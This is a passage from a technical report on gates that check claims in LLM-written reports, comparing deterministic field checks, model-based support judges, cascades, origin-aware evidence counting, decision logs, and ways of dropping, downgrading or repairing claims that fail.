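The symbol $\land$ means "and", and $\lor$ means "or". The first branch identifies the device, and the second gives enough information about the damage to write from. If the expert has no serial number, the first branch fails, but the model can still write if the input contains the category, a description of the damage and the party involved. If the description is missing too, both branches fail and the system blocks the draft. The category appears in both branches, so the model can never write without it.

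If the input contains a safety-critical term, another rule requires the expert to supply the type of failure and the regulatory risk category as well. Smaller omissions produce a warning but don't block the draft. All these checks take less than 20 milliseconds on average. In testing they found every missing item, as expected of code that looks for required fields.

A check like this could have stopped the models in the Android study from writing about the LG phone, whose data justified no findings. But it can't verify that a field's content is correct. It also doesn't stop the model from inventing a serial number when the input qualifies under the second branch, so the finished text needs checking as well.

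### Checking the finished text

HAIMEDA uses different checks for different parts of the text. For dates, identifiers and numbers, code extracts the values from the input and the report and compares them. It allows for different formats, so 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 count as the same date. Gupta's gate, by contrast, treated 2400.0 and 2400.00 as different numbers.

HAIMEDA compares whole statements by measuring their similarity. A small neural network turns each sentence into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for sentences with related meanings. The system calculates five similarity scores, some from embeddings and some from shared words. By default, two statements match if their combined score is above 45% and the five scores agree well enough. The comparison runs in both directions, so it can also reveal facts that the report left out.

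Sigloch and Benzmüller ran 100 tests of each component on correct, altered and incomplete text. The checks caught 83% of invented dates, identifiers and numbers, and 72% of invented statements. They detected 90% of missing values and 65% of missing statements. The deterministic checks missed some invented values because code can compare only the values that its search patterns match. The researchers do not report a false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how many correct statements the expert would have to review to achieve these detection rates.

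Similarity between a claim and its source is also poor evidence that the source supports the claim. "The pump failed before the fall" and "the pump failed after the fall" share nearly all their words, but an insurer might pay in one case and not in the other. Sigloch and Benzmüller acknowledge that a plausible but invented statement can be very close to a true one.

HAIMEDA reportedly reduced the time needed to produce a report by 30%, based on six reports by one expert, three written with the system and three without. With the system, writing took half as long and searching documents took a third less time, but the final review took twice as long. The comparison covers the whole system, including the model's drafting, so it doesn't show how much time the checks alone save or add.

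### How a model judges support

A more direct way to check a paraphrase is to ask whether the passage supports it. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* presents a common form of this task, in which the checker receives a document and a claim and answers whether the document supports it. People have already labelled each pair, so researchers can score the checker's answers.

Three kinds of model can do this:

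- An *entailment classifier* is a fairly small model that developers train on labelled pairs of texts. It estimates the probability that the first text implies the second.
- A general language model can follow written instructions. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, tell the model to judge only from the evidence. It must mark a claim as unsupported if any important part is missing, contradicted, embellished or too broad.
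- A *decision model*, a type that several companies released in 2026, picks one of the permitted answers and attaches a probability, without writing any text.

Some benchmarks label each claim as supported, refuted, or lacking enough evidence. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) calls this three-way scheme standard.

The checker needs to be given the evidence, because models are unreliable when they judge claims from memory. In a study described in Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, models without outside evidence scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1 when rating the accuracy of claims. Giving models curated evidence helped more than using a smarter model did.

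If the claim record doesn't point to a passage, the system has to search for one. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) describes a checker that divides documents into chunks of 15 sentences, selects the five most relevant and looks for one that supports the claim. This reduces the amount of text to compare with the claim, but a claim that draws on two distant passages may fail even if they support it together.

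If the model returns a probability, the program compares it with a threshold to reach a verdict. A higher threshold stops more unsupported claims but also rejects more supported ones.

### How accurate the checkers are

The test portion of LLM-AggreFact contains 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. About 78% of them are supported, so a checker that accepted everything would be right 78% of the time. The leaderboard therefore uses *balanced accuracy*, which is

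$$\frac{\text{share of supported claims accepted} + \text{share of unsupported claims rejected}}{2}.$$

A checker that accepts everything scores 50%. The leaderboard calculates this figure for each dataset and then averages the 11 results.

When Hobbs and Hinson consulted the leaderboard in mid-November 2026, a decision model called nimble-v4-max led with 79.5%, and the top five systems were within a point of one another. Hobbs and Hinson's own system, GauntletScore, also scored 79.5%. Scores differ much more between datasets than between these systems. The leaders score about 89% on one set of long answers, but only about 60% on ExpertQA, a set of answers to expert-written questions.

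GauntletScore combines the answers of three models, called readers. Hobbs and Hinson compared the combination with each reader on a sample of 2,992 claims.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A, a decision model | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Reader B, a decision model | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Reader C, a general frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
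| All three combined | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

Readers A and C are only a point apart in balanced accuracy, but they would make very different gates. Reader C stops about 12 more of every 100 unsupported claims than Reader A, but it also wrongly rejects about 10 more of every 100 supported claims. I expect most teams would prefer Reader C for a clinical report, even though it still lets through a fifth of the unsupported claims.

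The combined system did not measurably outperform Reader C in balanced accuracy. Hobbs and Hinson sell the system and keep the readers' identities secret, so outsiders can verify the score but can't rerun the test. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) cautions against treating a majority vote among models as the truth. Someone still has to compare the verdicts with reliable labels.

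Combining readers did help with news summaries, where a single wrong detail is often easy to miss among several correct sentences. Reader A caught 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries when it read each one whole. The combined system, which breaks each summary into parts, caught 33. This improvement is another reason to avoid merged claims.

Other tests also show how much the choice of model matters. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared models with a human annotator on 492 sentences from summaries. Qwen3-32B, the most accurate, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on up to 29%. But a more expensive model isn't always better. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* found no clear difference between eight models that judged whether 624 citations supported their claims.

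Average accuracy can also hide weakness on the claims that matter most. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada et al., 2026) tested six models on 1,913 claims in Japanese. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the user's question than on supplementary ones. If this carries over to reports, a gate will make mistakes more often on the main findings than on the background.

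Some of the apparent errors are probably faults in the benchmarks. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) identifies ambiguous and wrong labels in several of them. According to *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), guidelines often don't specify how much common sense annotators may use. For example, if a source says that a company has its head office in Paris, one annotator may accept the claim that the company is French and another may not.

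### Sending only doubtful claims to a costlier model

A *cascade* gives every claim to a cheap checker and sends only the doubtful ones to a costlier checker. If the cheap checker costs $c_1$ per claim, the costlier one costs $c_2$, and a share $s$ of the claims goes on to the second, the average cost per claim is about

$$c_1 + s\,c_2.$$

In a simulation by do Rosario and Atef, a cascade of two models checked 495 claims from the development portion of LLM-AggreFact. The cheaper model was Jev, a decision model, and the more expensive one was GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. The cascade kept Jev's verdict when Jev was confident either way and used Astra's otherwise. On average, about 30% of the claims went to Astra.

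| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| Cascade | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |
| Astra alone | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |

The differences in balanced accuracy are too small to establish with 495 claims. The evidence is much stronger that Jev and Astra differ in how many unsupported claims they accept. The cascade costs a third as much as Astra, but it probably lets more unsupported claims through.

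Most of the saving comes from using Astra less. Sending a similar share of claims to Astra at random cost $2.81 and gave a balanced accuracy of 73.4%. Choosing by confidence did better at all six escalation rates the researchers tried, but by margins that could be due to chance. Jev's confidence is only a moderate guide to its mistakes. It is higher for a randomly chosen correct verdict than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers, Do Rosario and Atef, work for a company that sells claim verification, which makes their fairly unflattering result for the cascade more credible.

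The main risk for a gate is that the first checker confidently accepts an unsupported claim, because the claim then never reaches the better checker. Designers can reduce this risk by requiring very high confidence. The checker in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* lets an entailment classifier accept a claim only if the classifier's confidence is above 0.99, and sends all other claims to a language model. GauntletScore skips Reader C only if Readers A and B both confidently find support. Those verdicts were right 98.7% of the time but covered only 20% of the claims, so Reader C still had to check the rest.

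*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) found a similar trade-off with maths problems. GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of a small model's wrong answers to hard problems. Two stronger checkers accepted only 5% to 9%, but one of them, GPT-4.1, rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong. The rate of wrong answers accepted also depended on which model wrote them. On easier problems, GPT-4o-mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model and 55% of those from a much larger one, whose mistakes were harder to spot. These rates may not apply to claims about documents, but a team that upgrades its writing model should retest its gate.

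Running code before a model doesn't create the same risk, as long as the code can't accept a claim that also needs interpretation. The code rejects any such claim that contains an invented identifier and passes the others to the model to check.

A pipeline can also send doubtful claims to a person. When Do Rosario and Atef kept only Jev's most confident verdicts, the share of unsupported claims it accepted fell from 23.2% to 2.1% among the claims it still judged, but 65% of all claims were left for someone else to check. Hobbs and Hinson warn that flagging true statements wastes experts' time and teaches them to ignore the checker.

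## Deciding whether the evidence supports a claim

Each check answers one question, such as whether a cited item exists or whether a passage supports a paraphrase. The gate must then combine the answers into a single decision on the claim. That decision is harder when a claim cites several pieces of evidence, because they may all repeat the same information.

### From cited records to a status

Santos-Grueiro gives a short algorithm for deciding whether evidence supports a claim in RARE-Guard, a set of controls for language models that analyse programs. The model supplies a claim and the identifiers of the records it cites as evidence. Each record is one observation from an analysis tool. Code then decides whether those records support the claim.

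1. It looks up each identifier in a table that the model cannot change. If an identifier is missing, the claim fails.
2. It keeps only the records that support the claim and are of the right type. A record of some text in a file is enough for the claim that the text is there. A claim that the program can delete files may need a path through the code that could actually run, and a claim that it did delete files may need a record of the program running.
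3. It counts these records. If there are fewer than the rule for this type of claim requires, the claim fails.
4. It groups records that have a common origin.
5. It counts the groups and compares the result with the same threshold. It then returns a status, with a reason if the claim failed.

If a claim passes, its status is *validated*. If it fails, the policy assigns *hypothesis*, *insufficient* or *blocked*, depending on the type of claim and the reason for the failure. A hypothesis is a downgraded claim. An insufficient claim can also appear in the report, but only with that label. Blocked, the strictest status, amounts to a rejection. An auditor can tell from the reason whether a record was missing, the support was too weak, or the records shared an origin.

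### One string in three tools

Suppose a program file contains a string that mentions copying passwords, and the model claims that the program can copy them. Suppose also that the rule for this kind of claim requires two pieces of supporting evidence. Three analysis tools display the string, and each produces a record with its own identifier. Each record also shows that reachable code refers to the string, so all three pass the type check.

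Let $Q$ be the set of records that qualify, $o(q)$ the origin of record $q$, and $k$ the threshold. A gate that counts records validates the claim if

$$|Q| \geq k,$$

and a gate that counts origins validates it if

$$|\{o(q) : q \in Q\}| \geq k.$$

Here $k = 2$. The first gate counts three records and validates the claim. The second gate finds that all three records come from the same location in the file, so it counts one origin and returns "insufficient", giving shared origin as the reason. If a separate record showed the program reading the password store while it ran, the second gate would count two origins and could validate the claim.

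An origin here is a place or an event, such as a location in a file or a step in a program's execution. Comparing the contents of records would work less well because the same text can occur in two unrelated places. Records with different locations can still depend on each other, for example if a program derived both from one earlier record. The table therefore stores how each record was produced, and a second grouping rule uses this history to trace records back to a common ancestor.

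### What grouping changed

Santos-Grueiro compared the two ways of counting on identical drafts, so any difference had to come from the gate. The first test used the same 20 programs and two models (GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2) as the experiment on unsafe actions. The second used 16 more programs and real output from three analysis tools, Ghidra, r2pipe and angr. The hostile programs contained text suggesting a capability they lacked.

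| Claims validated | Counting records | Counting origins |
|---|---|---|
| First test: false claims with a shared origin | 23 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| First test: supported claims | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Real tool output: false claims with a shared origin | 32 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Real tool output: supported claims | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Real tool output: false claims, clean programs | 6 of 32 | 6 of 32 |
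| Real tool output: false claims, harmless text added | 4 of 32 | 4 of 32 |

Santos-Grueiro replayed the first test without the information about shared origins, so that every record seemed to have its own origin. The grouping gate then made the same decision as the simpler gate in all 384 cases, which shows that this information caused the difference between them.

In the second test, half of the false claims had records from a single location. The other 16 had records that came from different locations but shared a common ancestor. The gate validated all 16 when it grouped records by location alone, and stopped them only when it also followed the links between records. A pipeline that stores only a file name and a position with each item would therefore miss this kind of dependence.

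The last two rows of the table contain errors that grouping did not correct. Grouping can reverse a decision only if the claim has already passed the first count and its records share a known origin. It does not improve the analysis either. Across 320 cases in the first test, the share in which the model completed the task and the gate made the right decision rose from 40.6% to only 47.8%.

Using several tools and tracking where the evidence comes from looks better than avoiding double counting by giving the model only one tool's output. In a subset of eight programs, no false claim passed when the models were given one tool's output at a time, mostly because the drafts cited no qualifying records for the false claims. But many supported claims failed too. The gate validated all 16 supported claims with Ghidra, but only 9 with r2pipe and 5 with angr. Some of that loss may come from the drafting,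 since the models wrote a new draft for each tool.

The zeros in the table should be read with caution because Santos-Grueiro wrote harmless programs for the study and recorded the origin of every relevant item before the models saw it. The tests therefore show that grouping works when the table of origins is correct and complete, but not how often such a table would be correct and complete for real malware. The gate cannot detect a dependence that nobody recorded.

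### Why the model should not do the grouping

The same problem arises in medicine, where one clinical trial can lead to several papers. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models treat such papers as separate evidence. In one case, about the migraine drug erenumab, the model starts with the main report of a trial called STRIVE. It can then receive either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE.

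When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 which of the two papers was independent of the first, it correctly chose ARISE in all ten calls. But when they gave it the later STRIVE paper in five separate calls and asked it to assess the combined evidence, it wrongly marked that paper as independent corroboration every time. The results were the same for two other treatments. The model did not make this mistake with exact repeats of a passage, so the problem seems to be papers that differ in content but come from the same trial.

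GPT-5.5 did better when it was told to combine evidence by trial and given labels showing which papers came from the same trial. In two further cases, its errors fell from four in five calls to none, and it still gave credit to the independent trial. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, made the error in every call with or without the instruction. Only five of the 14 cases isolate this question, and the researchers selected them, so the error rates are weak evidence of how the models would do on medical papers in general. A pipeline that already has the labels can count the trials in code, which works the same way whichever model writes the report.

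Another reason to keep the origin data out of the model's reach comes from *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), which finds that a stated source changes how much weight a model gives to evidence, even if nothing confirms the source. Anyone who can write into the model's input could therefore make weak evidence look stronger. The same paper points out that three agents may provide much less independent information than their number suggests if they share a model family, a document collection or a tool. Likewise, agreement among three model-based gates is weak confirmation if all three run on the same model.

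### How much a repeated source is worth

Counting records that share an origin as one piece of evidence is exactly right only if they are copies of one another. Three doctors who read the same X-ray can all be misled by the same fault in the image, but each may notice something the others miss. Their agreement is stronger evidence than one doctor's opinion, but weaker than agreement among three doctors who read separate X-rays.

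Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the difference for a simple artificial case. A source issues three reports on a yes-or-no question, and each report is right 65% of the time. The *dependence* between reports is the correlation between their being right, from 0 for reports that err independently to 1 for copies. If three agreeing reports are worth $w$ independent ones, they multiply the odds in favour of the claim by

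$$\left(\frac{0.65}{0.35}\right)^{w}.$$

The last column of the table applies this to a claim that starts out at 50%.

| Dependence | Worth of three agreeing reports ($w$) | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74.1% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 68.8% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65.0% |

Even at a dependence of 0.3, the three reports are worth less than two independent ones. A rule that requires two independent reports therefore correctly rejects the claim, whether it uses the exact weights or counts the source once. Under a stricter rule, counting each source once can cause a false rejection. Two sources with three such reports each are worth about 3.4 independent reports, but a gate that counts each source once gets only two, so it wrongly rejects the claim if the rule requires three.

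A strong model might judge these weights better than a fixed rule. In the artificial case, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within about 0.002 of the correct weight at the two middle levels of dependence. Telling them to count each source once made their answers worse when the reports were independent. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three copies of one report as worth 2.9 reports, when the correct value was 1.

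However, Shao and colleagues told the models exactly how reliable and how dependent the reports were. A pipeline seldom has these numbers, and if it did, code could apply the formula without a model. If the dependence is unknown, counting the reports as one is more cautious. This loses some supported claims but never treats repetition as confirmation.

### A gate that only reads

A gate often fails a claim for a small reason, such as one word that is too strong. In *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime*, Nguyen and Tran (2026) argue against letting the gate change the word and pass the claim. In their system, AI agents do the work and may propose that a task is complete, but only a separate verifier can accept the proposal. The verifier can read the work and the evidence but can't change either.

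They give two reasons why a verifier should not repair the work it checks. If it repaired a faulty piece of work and then recorded a success, nobody could tell from the log whether the original had passed. The repaired version would also have no independent check, because only the verifier that wrote it would have examined it. Both reasons apply equally to a gate that rewords a claim in a report.

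A gate can still downgrade a claim under this rule. It sets the claim's status to "hypothesis", and the renderer prints the claim in a fixed, weaker form approved in advance. The model does any other rewording, and the new version then goes through the gate. RARE-Guard makes a small exception by letting its code repair the syntax of a malformed record, but the code cannot fill in missing meaning or restore a claim that the gate has downgraded.

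The data from Nguyen and Tran's system provide little evidence about how well the arrangement works. The verifier accepted 1,791 of 1,800 proposals with a known outcome, or 99.5%. Nearly all of these came from a single source of automated reporting. Only 17 of the recorded events came from real use, and the verifier blocked 8 of them. Nguyen and Tran present the study as a description of a design and claim no improvement in results.

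They also tested a second checker that could give advice but not block anything. It flagged 518 samples as risky, and only 2 of the flags were right. They kept it advisory. Running a new check this way first is an easy precaution, since this one would have stopped hundreds of sound proposals if it had been able to block them.

### Undecided claims

Sometimes a gate cannot reach a decision, for example because a source is offline, a model-based check times out, or the evidence covers only part of the claim. A gate that fails closed withholds the claim in all these cases. A separate status for them is still useful, because undecided claims and unsupported claims call for different next steps. Fetching the source again may settle an undecided claim, but it won't help one that the source contradicts.

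Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, show how easily the two can get mixed up. Their checker deals with search answers that rely on a source with an undisclosed interest, such as a product review by someone who earns a commission. An answer has this fault only if four things are true:

- The source has a relevant relationship with the product.
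- The answer adopts the source's claim.
- The relationship affects how a reader should take the claim.
- The answer does not disclose it.

The pipeline records each condition as yes, no or unresolved. If a search for commercial ties finds nothing because the source's archive is incomplete, the first condition stays unresolved. A system with only yes and no would probably record "no", and a later reader would assume the review was independent.

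Zhou and colleagues also distinguish undecided claims from broken records. If a field is missing or a checksum is wrong, the checker rejects the whole record and reports the reason, without labelling the answer. It rejected all 192 records that the researchers deliberately damaged. This confirms that the code follows its specification, but they did not test whether people or models can judge the four conditions correctly.

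A designer must also decide how many conditions the gate has to resolve before it settles a claim. The checker of Zhou and colleagues requires an answer on all four. Each condition has three possible values, which gives $3^4 = 81$ combinations, and only $2^4 = 16$ of them have no unresolved value. A more lenient rule would settle the case as soon as one condition is false, since the fault exists only when all four are true. It would settle 66 combinations and leave 15 undecided. Both rules are logically sound. The lenient rule needs fewer checks, while the strict one gives an auditor a complete record. For most reports the lenient rule seems sufficient, because a claim that cites a non-existent source should fail whatever the other checks find. These numbers count possible combinations, so they do not predict how many real claims would stay undecided.

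RARE-Guard has no separate status for undecided claims. It can return "insufficient" both for a claim with an unknown identifier and for one with weak evidence, and only the reason it gives distinguishes the two. This works as long as later steps read the reason. Nguyen and Tran give one kind of undecided case its own outcome, "skipped", so that it doesn't disappear from the statistics. It covers proposals that the verifier did not accept and that the system has not yet stopped or sent for repair. Leaving undecided claims out of the count overstates how often the gate reaches a decision, while counting them as rejections makes the evidence look worse than it is.

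### What the decision log must hold

Readers can't check a decision if the log records only "rejected". For each claim, RARE-Guard logs the records cited, their types, their origins before and after grouping, the rule, the reason, the final status and where the claim appears in the report. The table shows what a log might contain for the password claim, including a few fields from the other two designs.

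| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Identifier and exact wording |
| Records cited | Three identifiers, one from each tool |
| Type of support | Reachable code refers to the string, in all three |
| Origins | Three records before grouping, one origin after |
| Rule | Version of the rule, with a threshold of two |
| Status and reason | Insufficient, shared origin |
| Place in the report | The field that prints the claim and its status |
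| Evidence version | Digest of the program file |
| Run | Time, and whether it was a test or real use |

The last field is easy to leave out. Without it, Nguyen and Tran's log would show an acceptance rate of 99.5% and hide that the verifier blocked almost half of the proposals from real use.

If a model made one of the judgments, the log should also record the model's name, its answer, and the passage it relied on. Nguyen and Tran acknowledge that their log does not yet identify the models. That would be a serious gap for a gate with model-based checks, because a provider can replace a model at any time, and the same claim may then get a different verdict.

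In the design by Zhou and colleagues, when a person corrects a decision, the system creates a new record that points to the old one and leaves the old one unchanged. An auditor can then see what information the gate had when the report went out.

A complete log also lets a team test a new rule on old drafts. Santos-Grueiro's replay needed no further model calls because the drafts, citations and origins were all on file. A team considering a higher threshold could apply it to last month's claims and see which decisions change.

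The log makes wrong decisions easier to find but doesn't prevent them. The gate in *CANONIC* (Hadley, 2026) accepts a claim if its terms are defined and it cites an entry from the declared period in a permanent ledger. In Hadley's own tests, passing this gate had no statistical relation to whether the content was true, because someone can write a false finding into the ledger and then cite it correctly.

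## Handling claims that fail the gate

When a gate rejects a claim, the pipeline can drop it, downgrade it, send it back to the model for repair, refer it to a person, or halt the report. The designer can choose a different response for each type of claim and each reason for failure.

| Response | What it protects | What it costs | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | Readers never see the failed claim | Correct claims that the gate rejected by mistake, and sometimes a caveat | Minor claims that no other claim depends on |
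| Downgrade | The information stays in the report | Readers may overlook the qualification | Claims with partial support that are worth knowing about |
| Repair pass | Good content with a small fault | Another model call, and a chance of new errors | Faults that the gate can name exactly |
| Refer to a person | Claims that need judgment | An expert's time | Main findings and undecided claims |
| Halt the report | Readers never see a broken report | A delay for the sound claims too | Faults that cast doubt on every decision |

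### Dropping claims

Dropping a failed claim is the simplest response, and how much this harms the report depends on how often the gate is wrong. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared dropping with two alternatives on 916 model-written answers from RAGTruth, a benchmark in which people have marked unsupported passages by hand. A detector had flagged all 916 answers as faulty. A language model then checked the 7,926 claims in them against the sources, and 3,014 failed.

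One failed claim was "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source gave the possible prison term but not the arrest date. Dropping the claim lost both details, while a model's rewrite, "She could face 15 years in prison," kept the supported one.

The researchers tried each response on all the answers and had three models judge the results. One judge was the same model as the checker, so the table gives the verdicts of Llama 3.1 70B, which comes from a different model family.

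| Response to a failed claim | Claims kept | Answers judged to contain unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.4% |
| Drop it | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Replace it with source text, or else drop it | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite it, or else replace it, or else drop it | 79.3% | 70.5% |

All three judges ranked the responses in this order, but the percentages are unreliable. Llama flagged 78.4% of the unrepaired answers that the human annotators had marked as clean. Nobody measured which version readers would find most useful.

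The checker was also far too strict. Of the 2,584 failed claims that the researchers could compare with the human annotations, only 40% overlapped with a passage that the annotators had marked, so dropping probably removed many claims that were fine. Because the checker was so strict, the pipeline edited 83.5% of the clean answers, and dropping removed an average of 2.7 claims from each one it edited.

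A pipeline can meet almost any accuracy target by dropping enough claims. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests a statistical method that drops claims so that a chosen share of answers should contain only supported ones. With a target of 95%, 97.2% of GPT-4o-mini's answers to one set of questions counted as fully supported, but only 10.8% had any content left. Empty answers count as fully supported because they contain no unsupported claims. Among the answers with some content, 78.5% were fully supported. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) found that stricter targets left fewer answers with any content in all six of its test configurations.

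Dropping a failed claim can also leave a conclusion in the report without its premise. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) deals with this by recording which claims depend on which, so that the filter keeps a claim only if it also keeps the claims it depends on. In its tests, the method reached 90% factuality while keeping almost 80% of the claims.

### How a report of supported claims can mislead

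A caveat creates a different problem, because the claim it qualifies can stand without it. Suppose a model drafts a report on a school tutoring programme with three claims:

1. The maths scores of tutored pupils rose by 12 points over the year.
2. The programme cost $300 per pupil.
3. The scores of similar pupils without tutoring rose by 11 points.

The evidence supports all three claims, but the model cites the wrong item for the third, so the gate rejects it. If the pipeline drops that claim, the report says only that tutored pupils gained 12 points and that the programme cost $300 each. Both statements are true and supported, but most readers will conclude that $300 buys about 12 points, when the missing comparison suggests it buys about one point.

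Formal methods for fact-checking can establish that a claim follows from the evidence, but a reader may infer more from the claim than it states. *SoK* (2026), a survey of these methods, treats this as a limit.

The order of claims can also mislead. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) had a model retell 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes with the same events in a different order, which implied different causes. FactScore, which checks facts one by one, scored 50.45 at telling the originals from the altered versions, where 50 is chance. GPT-4o-mini did only somewhat better, at 64.23, when it judged whole texts. Newer models may do better, but a method that checks each fact separately doesn't check their order, whichever model it uses.

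Models also leave out qualifications even without a gate. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, found that the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times higher in model-written summaries of medical articles than in summaries by human experts. Developers have since replaced the models in that study, but a designer still can't assume that the draft will include every important caveat.

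Asking a second model whether anything is missing doesn't work well. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, made 500 pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error. When the error was an added or altered fact, the model judges scored the flawed note below the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the prompt and set-up. When the error was a missing fact, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%.

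The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the consultation transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. It still missed most omissions, so it is better to protect important caveats before the gate runs. In the tutoring example, the record for the first claim could list the third claim as a required companion, and the renderer would print both or neither. Fan and colleagues achieved the same effect in their brain study by putting both counts in a single claim.

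The addition can be short. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a study of misleading news previews, found that restoring the missing background or condition was often enough to prevent the wrong inference. Knowing in advance which caveats matter is difficult and usually takes someone who knows the subject.

### Downgrading claims

If only one of the ten schools in the tutoring evidence had a comparison group, the gate could downgrade the third claim to "At one school, pupils without tutoring gained almost as much." That is better than dropping the comparison or presenting it as a result for all ten schools.

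Calling a claim a hypothesis is appropriate when the evidence partly supports it. It doesn't suit a claim whose only fault is a wrong identifier, because the evidence may be excellent and the label would understate it. It also doesn't suit a claim that the evidence contradicts, because even a tentative version would be wrong.

A downgrade also has to last. Santos-Grueiro's RARE-Guard stores each claim's status with the claim, and a hypothesis can become a validated claim only if new evidence passes another check. The experiments included no attempts to restore a downgraded claim without new evidence, so they did not test this rule.

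### Tracing two claims through VERITYGATE

Gupta's study of credit-card recommendations measures how much a repair pass helps. His checker, VERITYGATE, has four gates, and a claim must pass all of them. The table follows the two simplified examples from the start of this report.

| Gate | Accepted claim: us-bank-altitude-go earns $1,031.00 with no fee | Rejected claim: citi-strata-elite beats amex-gold on dining by $691.60 |
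|---|---|---|
| Does the cited evidence exist? | ev_5 exists | ev_7 exists |
| Are the names permitted? | us-bank-altitude-go is on the list | amex-gold is not on the list |
| Do the numbers match? | 1031.00 is on the list | 691.60 is on the list |
| Is the evidence of the right type? | A fee claim cites a fee calculation | A comparison cites a category winner |

The second claim passes three gates but fails on one name, amex-gold. The checker returns a message that this name is not allowed, and the model can try again.

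In the repair pass, the model receives the original prompt with up to ten error messages and writes a complete new list of claims. The gates check this list, and the pipeline keeps whichever version has fewer failing claims, then drops the claims that still fail. The checks take a median of about 9 microseconds for an explanation with 14 claims, so a repair pass takes little longer than the extra model call.

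### What the repair pass changed

Gupta combined 50 artificial spending profiles with three goals, such as earning cashback, to get 150 cases. Three models explained each case twice, once with the full evidence and lists of permitted names and numbers, and once with only a brief summary. He ran the experiment both without repair and with one repair pass, which gave 900 explanations in each setting.

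The table gives the results for explanations written with the full evidence. *Survival* is the share of a model's claims that pass all four gates. The last column is the average number of claims in a draft, calculated by dividing the number of verified claims by the survival rate.

| Model | Survival, before and after repair | Verified claims per explanation | Claims drafted per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
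| GPT-4o-mini | 19.7% → 28.0% | 1.60 → 1.74 | 8.1 → 6.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.1% → 41.3% | 4.29 → 3.58 | 10.7 → 8.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% → 54.3% | 7.15 → 6.67 | 13.7 → 12.3 |

With repair, the number of verified claims readers see per explanation fell by 0.71 for Llama and 0.47 for Sonnet, both statistically significant changes. It rose by 0.14 for GPT-4o-mini, the smallest model, which is within the range of chance (95% confidence interval −0.17 to +0.47). The survival rates make repair look helpful, especially for GPT-4o-mini, but they don't measure how many verified claims readers see.

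The survival rate rose mostly because the models made fewer claims. After repair, GPT-4o-mini's explanations had about two fewer failing claims on average, but hardly any more verified ones. If the explanations had still averaged 8.1 claims, 1.74 verified claims would have meant a survival rate of only 21.4%.

The rule for choosing between the two versions probably contributes to this. It would pick a second draft with three good claims and four bad ones over a first draft with seven good and five bad. A pipeline could avoid this by keeping the passing claims unchanged and asking the model to replace only the others, though Gupta did not test this approach.

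The survival rate can also mislead when no claims are repaired. When GPT-4o-mini received only the brief summary, its survival rate rose to 26.1%, but it produced only 1.29 verified claims per explanation, compared with 1.60 otherwise. It made fewer claims, so it had fewer chances to fail. Gupta therefore reports the survival rate and the number of verified claims together.

A second repair pass, tried only with Sonnet, gave no clear gain. Survival changed by +0.77 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.22 to +2.81.

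### Why most remaining failures concern claim type

After one repair pass, at least 97% of each model's failing claims broke a rule about what type of evidence a claim must cite. All 841 of Sonnet's failing claims did, and only one of them also had a number error. Under these rules, for example, a comparison has to cite the item that names the best card in a category, and a fee claim has to cite a fee calculation.

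Gupta examined 139 of these failures from a smaller run, and in 138 the model had cited the wrong type of item. Of the 40 failed fee claims, 25 cited a category winner. The right item was usually available, since other claims of the same type about the same case had cited it.

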